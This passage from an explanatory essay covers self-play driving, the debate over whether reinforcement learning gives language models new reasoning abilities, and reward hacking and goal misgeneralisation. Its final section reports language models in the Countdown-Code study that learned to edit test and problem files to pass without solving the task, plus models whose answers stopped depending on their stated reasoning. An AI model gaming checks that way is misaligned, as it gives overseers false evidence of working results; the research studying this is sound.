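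The simulated drivers were also unpredictable by design. Each had different reward weights, up to 5% sometimes could not see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked sharply for no reason. The policy learned to drive safely without relying on everyone else to cooperate. This should also help among human drivers. However, the other cars in the benchmarks mostly followed simple programmed rules, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the policy would drive among people.

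If the reward leaves out a traffic convention, self-play can find a different but reliable way of deciding who goes first. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, later trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with no reward for yielding at the stop lines where side roads meet main roads. They then set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if both kept going. None of the cars collided, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of encounters, even though it had priority under the traffic rules. Hiding the stop lines changed who yielded in only one encounter.

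### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried to learn human conventions from recordings instead of writing them into the reward, which was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. They trained an imitation policy on 30 minutes of human driving, then ran self-play for the equivalent of about 63 years of driving, with λ = 0.075. Their penalty reverses the order of the two policies in the $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term that Diplodocus uses. It mainly penalizes a policy for dropping actions that people take, whereas the Diplodocus penalty mainly penalizes actions that people rarely take.

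The researchers tested the policy's compatibility with people by placing it in recorded traffic, where every other road user followed its real-life path.

| Measure | Without demonstrations | With 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions where the policy was at fault | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Leaving the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reaching the destination without either | 96.7% | 96.8% |
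| Average distance ahead of or behind the human driver | 13.3 m | 5.6 m |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |

The demonstrations cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and the share of those collisions above the 15 mph severity threshold fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. But the car left the road more often, so its overall success rate, which is the measure closest to the reward, barely changed. The policy trained with demonstrations still drove much more like a person than the other policy did.

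The policy did more than copy people. The imitation policy alone succeeded in only 37% of these tests, and a system trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of driving had more at-fault collisions (1.6%), despite a higher realism score (0.755). The variety of training scenes also mattered a lot. With the same 30 minutes of demonstrations, the at-fault collision rate fell from 14% with ten scenes to 0.7% with 50,000. The starting positions and destinations in all these scenes came from real traffic, so even the version trained without demonstrations had some information about how people drive.

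Part of the improvement may have little to do with conventions. Discounting favors early arrival, and the policy without demonstrations finished its journeys in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the policy with them. Changing the reward to remove this incentive might have prevented some of the collisions. The recorded drivers also could not react to the car, so the tests measured how well it fitted in with past human driving, not whether it could negotiate with a live driver.

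Researchers disagree about how closely to tie self-play to human behaviour. *SPACeR* (2025), which uses a large model of human driving as its reference, warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that an earlier penalty for deviating from human driving ties policies to the recordings and prevents self-play from exploring freely beyond them. Both concerns are reasonable, because such a penalty does not distinguish between habits that other drivers rely on and habits that are merely common. It discourages driving on the wrong side of the road, but also driving better than people usually do.

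### What the objective left out

Cornelisse and colleagues blame incompatible conventions on "reward underspecification", because very different policies can earn a high score. In the road example, though, the reward for passing safely is correct. The problem is who the policy meets during training. If $h$ is the way people drive, the designers want

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi \text{ drives among } h]$$

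where $R$ is the return. Self-play instead looks for a policy that does well among its own copies. Among copies, keeping left and keeping right both earn 1. Among people who keep right, keeping left earns 0. The reward can therefore express the goal, and self-play did find an optimum, so neither an expressive limit nor a search limit explains the failure.

The objective "succeed among people" is fully specified only once the designers say how people behave, which a system cannot deduce from the laws of physics or the aim of arriving safely. Designers can write conventions into the reward, as Gigaflow's designers did with lane direction, but some are hard to write down. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded at a stop line, and they suggest learning such behaviour from human data.

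Another option is to train agents among recorded human drivers instead of copies of themselves. When Cornelisse and colleagues did this, the at-fault collision rate in recorded traffic was 0.2–0.3%, lower than with penalised self-play. But it rose to 0.8–1.2% when the agents drove among copies of themselves, probably because they had never trained with drivers who react.

A system could also learn the local convention after training. If it had practised with some partners who keep left and others who keep right, it could watch which side the first few cars use and do the same, though it would still be getting the convention from people. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues noted that methods for cooperating with people without human data had achieved some success in simplified settings, but that nobody had shown them to be competitive with people in large cooperative environments.

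## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities

AlphaStar began by imitating human players, and a language model similarly begins by learning to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing. Researchers call the model at the start of reinforcement learning the base model. It can already solve some mathematical problems and write some working programs, though often unreliably. Reinforcement learning then greatly raises its scores. Researchers disagree about whether the model learns to solve new problems or only becomes more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

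### Rewarding answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each solution the model writes. It compares the final answer to a mathematical problem with a known one, or runs a computer program through a set of tests. A widely used training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and each solution $i$ receives a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Its advantage is

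$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. The policy-gradient update then applies the same advantage to every step of the solution.

If one solution in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.26. If eight are correct, each correct solution has an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives rare successes more weight, which partly offsets their rarity.

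If all the solutions in a group of 16 fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that problems just beyond a model's reach are the most likely to produce such groups. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in a group of 16. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, it would need about 62,500 groups on average to produce one success. This is the same difficulty as in the corridor problem, but with a page of reasoning instead of twenty steps.

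The Chinese company DeepSeek tested what reinforcement learning could achieve by itself. It trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without the usual first stage of imitating worked solutions, because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit exploration (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The reward depended only on the final answer and the format. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model generated 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions.

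On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's success rate in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew much longer, and it checked its work and tried alternatives more often. DeepSeek did not directly reward any of these habits.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights, DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model that had learned from a great deal of human text and already solved 15.6% of the problems. The reward also did not cover some things readers care about, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language in a later model, performance fell slightly.

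### Counting successes over many attempts

A single-attempt score cannot distinguish a model that never solves a problem from one that solves it occasionally. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 1%, pass@1 is 1% but pass@256 is about 92%. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

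Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while leaving it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and after training it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%. But with many attempts per problem, the trained model's average success rate can't get above 50%, while the base model's exceeds 50% at 69 attempts and reaches 92% at 256.

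Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion, on six benchmarks that ranged from school arithmetic to AIME. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the largest base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

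They also followed one 7-billion-weight model through training on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

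Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by only three points and pass@256 fell by more than four.

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which were among those 23. Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to generate the trained model's solutions. The likelihoods were well within the range for the base model's own solutions, though the researchers checked only two problems. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base model and are bounded by it.

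Yue and colleagues' results are stronger evidence that the range of problems a model can solve does not grow than that it shrinks. They compared six training algorithms, and after training with three of them, pass@256 on the new problems was equal to the base model's or slightly higher. The losses in the table are also modest, at about five points after 450 steps.

The network itself was not what held the models back. Yue and colleagues examined a 7-billion-weight model that had learned by imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. It beat its base model at every number of attempts. So a network of this size could represent better reasoning, but reinforcement learning had not found it. (DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through reinforcement learning, so some of what the small model copied may have come from rewards after all.)

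Yue and colleagues think the contrast with Go arises because there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves. A model learning from scratch would almost never produce a correct solution, so it needs to learn from human text first. But most attempts that depart far from what it learned there are nonsense and fail, so reinforcement learning pushes the model back towards what it already does. They limit this conclusion to current methods and suggest better exploration and longer interaction with an environment as possible solutions.

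### What pass@k measures

A model can reach a correct final answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models don't guess every number equally often, but the risk clearly grows with the number of attempts, $k$.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 school-level arithmetic problems. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge, compared with four of six for the trained model.

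Judging whether a solution's reasoning is valid is harder than it sounds. One of the base model's solutions, reproduced as correct, is to a problem about residents who own rings, golf clubs, spades and candy. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so the model still gets the right answer, 73.

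Lucky guesses don't explain the whole result, because the same pattern appeared in programming, where passing every test by accident is very unlikely. A more basic difficulty is that a language model, like a network choosing moves in Go, normally gives every possible answer some probability. With unlimited attempts, every model would solve every problem, so pass@k measures only what a model can do in a limited number of attempts. A model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could still have a true success rate of up to about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence.

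Whether a rare success counts as an ability also depends on how people use the model. Someone with a proof checker can sample 10,000 proofs and keep the one that passes, but someone asking a medical question has no such checker, so one correct answer among 256 doesn't help them. For that person, raising the success rate from 1% to 90% lets the model do something it couldn't usefully do before. Pass@k is more informative about exploration, since it indicates which correct solutions training could still find and reinforce.

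### Training for longer

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models they tested had not trained long enough. NVIDIA researchers developed a method of prolonged training called ProRL. A related report, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), describes training a 1.5-billion-weight model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Training included a penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model. Whenever progress stalled or scores dropped, the team replaced the reference with a more recent copy, so the penalty did not keep the model close to its starting point throughout training.

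Average scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These figures don't settle the dispute, because they measure average performance per attempt, not success over many attempts. Part of the gain on puzzles came only from formatting. The base model kept putting its answers in a box instead of between the tags it had been told to use, so it failed even simple arithmetic. On harder types of puzzle, the trained model often made no meaningful progress.

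Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Several of them had also worked on ProRL. For each question, they recorded whether the model had solved it at least once before training and after it. For the second version of the ProRL model, the counts were:

| Questions solved | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
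| Before and after training | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only after training | 9 | 39 |
| Only before training | 62 | 113 |
| Neither | 127 | 666 |

Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a question that a model solves once in 5,000 attempts can count as solved in one test and unsolved in the next. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and there were 48 gains and 175 losses.

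The base model had already solved 91% of the questions in the mathematics benchmarks, which left little room for gains. This is a weaker explanation for the results in the other subjects, where the model had failed on more than a third of the questions.

The average also combines tasks with very different results. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, training raised the success rate with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both the original and trained models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the original model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with 40% for the original. On three other puzzles, the trained model did better at every number of attempts tested.

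*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides. It proposes that early training concentrates on solutions the model is already likely to produce, which can narrow the range of problems it can solve, and that prolonged training then encourages exploration and widens that range. This may happen in some cases, but the order isn't reliable. Wu and colleagues saw the opposite on two mathematics benchmarks, where models solved more problems partway through training but ended up solving fewer than at the start.

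### Tasks the base model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wanted a task that no model could have learned from existing text, so in *RL Grokking Recipe* they invented a programming language for the machines in *Manufactoria*, a 2010 game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A model with 4 billion weights tried each of the 100 test puzzles 128 times and failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000.

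Ordinary GRPO made no progress, as the advantage formula predicts. Sun and colleagues next gave partial credit for each test a program passed. The partial scores rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with almost no fully correct programs. They then rewarded only complete success. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before rising suddenly, and the trained model solved the whole test set.

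This is strong evidence against a fixed limit set by the base model. The test puzzles and the language were new, and no teacher supplied solutions. The goal of a fully correct program stayed the same throughout, so the model originally failed because its search was limited, which partial credit helped to overcome. If giving the correct programs even a tiny probability counted as already having the ability, as a sceptic could argue, no training could ever teach a model anything.

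This training method doesn't always work. On a harder family of *Manufactoria* puzzles, the model's partial-credit score rose a little, but it still solved none of them completely. Practising on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only certain kinds worked. Practice on matching colour patterns led to success on the target family, while practice on equally difficult puzzles that treat colours as binary digits did not.

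Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls and tested it on changed versions of the problems. It solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features it had practised separately, compared with almost none before training. It still solved almost none of the problems that required a different idea, such as noticing that a special starting position makes the motion repeat exactly.

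### Long solutions from more reliable steps

Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$$

If training raises the model's chance of getting each of the five steps right to 70%, its chance of solving the problem becomes $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$. That is about seventy times higher than before training, even though the model was already able to do every step.

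In February 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues tested this idea in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with four artificial systems of algebra, including one based on a Rubik's Cube and another on reversible knitting instructions. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, the trained model solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, and its average success rate on these was about 60%.

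Some of these problems were probably solvable before, though only rarely. At the example's success rate of 0.0024, a model has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, so it would usually have none. The later success rate of 60% is still much too high to be chance.

The experiment weakens the contrast Yue and colleagues draw between learning new abilities and sampling old ones more efficiently, because a small improvement in old abilities can produce a new one when a task needs many of them in a row. Training also made Llama and Gemma worse at certain single operations they had mastered, while producing larger gains elsewhere. Qwen mostly avoided this. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to the objective, which rewards average performance over all problems, so performance on one kind can fall if gains on others outweigh the loss.

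### Whether models learn to combine skills

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to combine steps, rather than just to get each step right more often. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that language models can learn new skills in reinforcement learning by combining ones they already have. They tested this by having models predict how functions transform a string of text. For example, if a model can already predict the output of a function that reverses a word and of another that doubles its letters, the new skill is predicting the output when one is applied after the other.

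*Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of problems in modular arithmetic and reported a result "in tension" with that of Yuan and colleagues. After reinforcement learning, models that had first seen worked examples of two-part chains could handle chains of three to five parts, but models that had learned only the individual parts didn't improve at all. The paper suggests that models needed at least some examples of combining the parts in this setting.

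The group formula may explain why the two experiments had different results. If a model almost never attempts a chain of the right form, all the solutions in its group fail and it learns nothing. Once examples have made such attempts common enough for a few to succeed, the model can learn from the reward. This may have been the case in only one of the two experiments.

*OMEGA* (2025) tested whether models could combine mathematical skills. Reinforcement learning often raised their accuracy above 69% on the separate skills, but they struggled with problems that required two skills at once, unless the skills were closely related. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases, as it did for the bouncing balls.

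*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines the order in which models learn to combine skills. It uses the number puzzle Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalised to puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, and to expressions with unfamiliar structures. They mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before nested ones such as a + (b × (c − d)), and some nested ones remained fragile.

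A weakness of most of these studies is that nobody knows exactly what the base model was trained on. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on chains of simple symbol replacements. The researchers then rewarded only correct final answers. The resulting model solved new problems that the original rarely solved even with far more attempts. When the researchers instead used a simpler method, fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions, performance improved early and then levelled off. This is good evidence that rewards can teach a model to build new strategies from known parts, at least in an artificial language.

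### A curriculum with a little teaching

In June 2026, Cai and colleagues tried to overcome the problem of groups in which every solution fails. They first sampled 256 solutions per problem to find which ones the model solved easily, rarely or never. They picked ten problems it rarely solved and ten that were slightly too hard for it, trained it to imitate worked solutions to those, and then continued with GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times for each of five models.

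The table gives average pass@256 over three mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the separate results.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

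On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The average for ordinary reinforcement learning includes a gain of 14 points for one model and a loss of 15 for another, so general claims about how reinforcement learning affects the range of problems a model can solve seem doubtful.

Before training, the five models left 538 problems unsolved between them. After training, they solved 226 of these but failed on 38 they had solved before.

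Rewards were not the only source of the new abilities, since the worked solutions came from a teacher. The abilities may also be less new than they seem. DeepSeek reports that the last model in the table scores 86% on AIME 2024 in a single attempt, whereas Cai and colleagues measured 0% before training, and only 16.7% with 256 attempts. A difference that large probably comes from the test conditions, such as a limit on the length of solutions. The model may therefore have already been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems when allowed longer solutions.

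### Models that set their own problems

Self-play could remove the need for someone to choose the problems in a curriculum. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one language model both invent programming puzzles and solve them. For example, it had to predict a short program's output or find an input that would produce a given output. Running the program gave the correct answer, so the system needed no human-written problems at this stage.

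The reward for inventing a puzzle is $1 - s$, where $s$ is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, except that the reward is zero when $s$ is zero. A puzzle that the solver gets right one time in four therefore earns 0.75. This makes the puzzles get harder as the solver improves, much as the opponent does when a program learns Go by playing itself. But the reward doesn't encourage puzzles beyond what the solver can sometimes solve, and in practice it doesn't distinguish a puzzle that is slightly too hard from one that is hopeless.

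Outside programming, answers often can't be checked by running code. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the solver's most common answer as the correct one. This works only while the solver is usually right. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, training reinforces the mistake. As the questions got harder, the share of these most common answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. More rounds therefore don't guarantee more progress, because the solver is rewarded for agreeing with itself even when it is wrong.

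A model that trains on problems it writes itself could keep writing familiar ones and never write one that exposes a gap in its abilities, even if a perfect checker grades its answers. Similarly, the Go program KataGo trained by playing against itself, and those games rarely produced the rings of stones that defeated it.

### The proofs of 2026

Most of these experiments used small models, but by the end of 2026 much larger systems had solved problems that experts had worked on for decades. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, May 2026). In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof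 with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026).

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples.

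The systems therefore found arguments that experts had not. Learning from human text did not limit them to what people already knew, and they could make discoveries even when their goal was as clearly specified as proving a given statement.

How much reinforcement learning contributed to this is a separate question. The public accounts give more detail on how people used the systems than on how the companies trained them. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until late in the work. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (December 2026), the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents that used an internal version of Gemini 4 to obtain a result in number theory, which Google DeepMind posted in December. Larger base models, better training text, human guidance, many agents working together and large numbers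 of attempts could each have contributed. Isolating the effect of rewards would require giving the same model, as it was before reinforcement learning, the same tools and number of attempts.

Proof checkers make the comparison with pass@k harder still. The Riemann proof was first released as 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. A system that made one mistake per million lines would have about a one in 24 million chance of writing it all correctly in one pass. But a system that can check each part as it goes can find and repair a mistake without starting again. Its success therefore depends much less on the chance of writing a whole solution correctly at once, which is what pass@k measures.

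## How clear objectives produce behaviour their designers did not intend

A proof checker accepts any valid proof, however the system found it. That freedom helped the systems of 2026 find arguments that experts had missed, but it counts against the claim that a clear objective limits a system to strategies its designers foresaw. A reward for an outcome gives equal credit to every method that achieves it, including methods the designers would have ruled out if they had thought of them.

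*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measures how loosely such a reward controls the method. The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion weights on 40 puzzle tasks. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, but only the answer earned a reward. They then cut the reasoning short at different points and checked how much this changed the model's probability of giving its final answer. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the answer depended less on the reasoning as training went on. On 18 tasks the dependence ended close to zero, so the model had in effect chosen its answer before it began to reason. The dependence increased reliably only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

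### Three cases of reward hacking

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of reward hacking, or earning a high reward in a way nobody wanted, in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the points as the reward, assuming they would reflect the goal.

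The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, yet it averaged 20% more points than human players. Circling also earned more than finishing the course in the normal way could, so the agent was not stuck at a local optimum that scored below the intended behaviour.

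In simulations, a system can also exploit weaknesses in the physics. Half-Cheetah is a standard test in which a flat, two-legged creature earns a reward for moving forward fast. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. The reward measured speed inside the simulation, which shows how a real body could move only if the simulation is accurate. The hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes exploited a similar flaw. Systems can exploit real hardware too. The paper also describes an evolutionary search that produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers instead of generating its own.

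In the third case, *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models the Countdown number puzzle as a small programming task, with one file for the problem and another for the tests, both of which the models could edit. Training rewarded the models for passing the tests, with a small additional reward for formatting. The stated goal was to solve the original puzzle correctly. The researchers could check this exactly but left it out of the reward. Some models learned to pass by changing the tests or the problem, without solving the puzzle.

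Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to do this. The other six got better at the real task, so models do not always learn to exploit a loophole in the reward. The researchers then took these six and, before reinforcement learning, trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model. All of the solutions passed the tests, but fewer than 200 (1.2%) did so by cheating. After reinforcement learning, one model with 7 billion weights cheated 96% of the time, while a Llama model of similar size stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before the imitation training, the 7-billion-weight model hardly ever cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy they tried.

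A few demonstrations made a rare behaviour common enough for the update to strengthen, the same search effect that helped models learn new skills.

### When a proxy can mislead

A proxy is a reward that stands in for what the designers really want, which Skalse and colleagues call the true reward. They define a pair of rewards as hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. With $J_1$ for the return under one reward and $J_2$ for the return under the other, the pair is hackable if some policies π and π′ satisfy

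$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

One example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic.

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The first policy scores higher on the proxy, but the owner prefers the second, so the pair is hackable. The designers could fix this by having the proxy also give 1 for the bedroom, provided the robot either always or never cleans a given room. Cleaning both rewarded rooms is then worth at least 2 to the owner, while cleaning only one is worth at most 2, even with the kitchen included.

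The repair fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 under both the new proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time averages 0.9 under the proxy but 1.9 under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise the return under one while lowering it under the other. They prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the policies include all stochastic ones (those that may choose actions at random), a pair is unhackable only in two trivial cases: one of the rewards gives every policy the same return, or the two rewards rank all policies identically.

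This happens because a return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Small changes to a stochastic policy's action probabilities can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction the environment allows. Each reward divides the possible shifts into those that raise its return and those that lower it. Unless both rewards divide them the same way, some shift raises one return and lowers the other. For the robot, that shift is spending a little less time on the attic and a little more on the kitchen.

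The problem remains even if we consider only good policies, on the assumption that training should discard the bad ones. The theorem still holds if the set contains only policies within some fixed margin of the best return, however small the margin. It also holds for policies that are nearly deterministic.

A reward for winning at Go passes the test if winning is all the designers want, because then the proxy and the true reward are the same. The theorem applies when the designers also care about something the reward leaves out, as people nearly always do outside games. Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward for a narrow task can't safely stand in for broad human values.

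That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the definition counts any reversal, however small or unlikely, including harmless ones where a policy does badly on the proxy but very well by the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the far-fetched example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they call very unlikely. They stress that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking, and they noted in 2022 that careful developers had usually avoided it. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show how often hacking happens.

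### Two ways out and what they cost

One way to avoid reward hacking is to restrict the policies a system can choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. All the deterministic policies in a finite environment form such a set.

Safe proxies are hard to recognise. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, the proxy gives 1 for each, and the robot must again clean each room always or never. The proxy is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, while the owner prefers the kitchen. So the designers need to know the true values fairly well before they can trust the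 proxy. A short list of permitted policies would also exclude good strategies that nobody had thought of, and finding those is a large part of the reason to use reinforcement learning.

The other remedy is to optimise less. In several experiments, the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Stopping in time avoids the collapse, but someone has to measure the true reward to know when to stop.

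Quantilisation chooses at random from a top-scoring fraction of policies instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose there are 1,000 policies and the highest-scoring one is an exploit. Full optimisation selects the exploit every time, while a random choice from the top 10% selects it 1% of the time. But the random choice also selects the best policy that isn't an exploit only 1% of the time. The penalties for departing from human play involve the same trade-off.

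Designers can also repair the reward when they know what the exploit looks like. In Countdown-Code, every exploit required changing a file, and a simple comparison can detect such a change. Penalising these changes brought the cheating rate of the most susceptible model below 20%, while its performance on the real task kept improving. Instructions that strictly forbade these changes also stopped the cheating, but the model's success at the real task fell to zero.

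### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

A system can also do something unintended when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin.

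Researchers trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated game levels for 200 million steps, always with a coin at the far right. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The coin is often on the agent's path, and the small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

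Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where the system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a different goal. It differs from reward hacking in the return the system earns under its training reward. The boat earned a very high return by circling for points, while the CoinRun agent earns a low return because it gets nothing for running past the coin.

During training, getting the coin and going right earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one mattered. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt whichever goal is easier to learn. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape.

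An agent can learn to pursue something other than its reward even when the two don't coincide exactly in training. In one experiment, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

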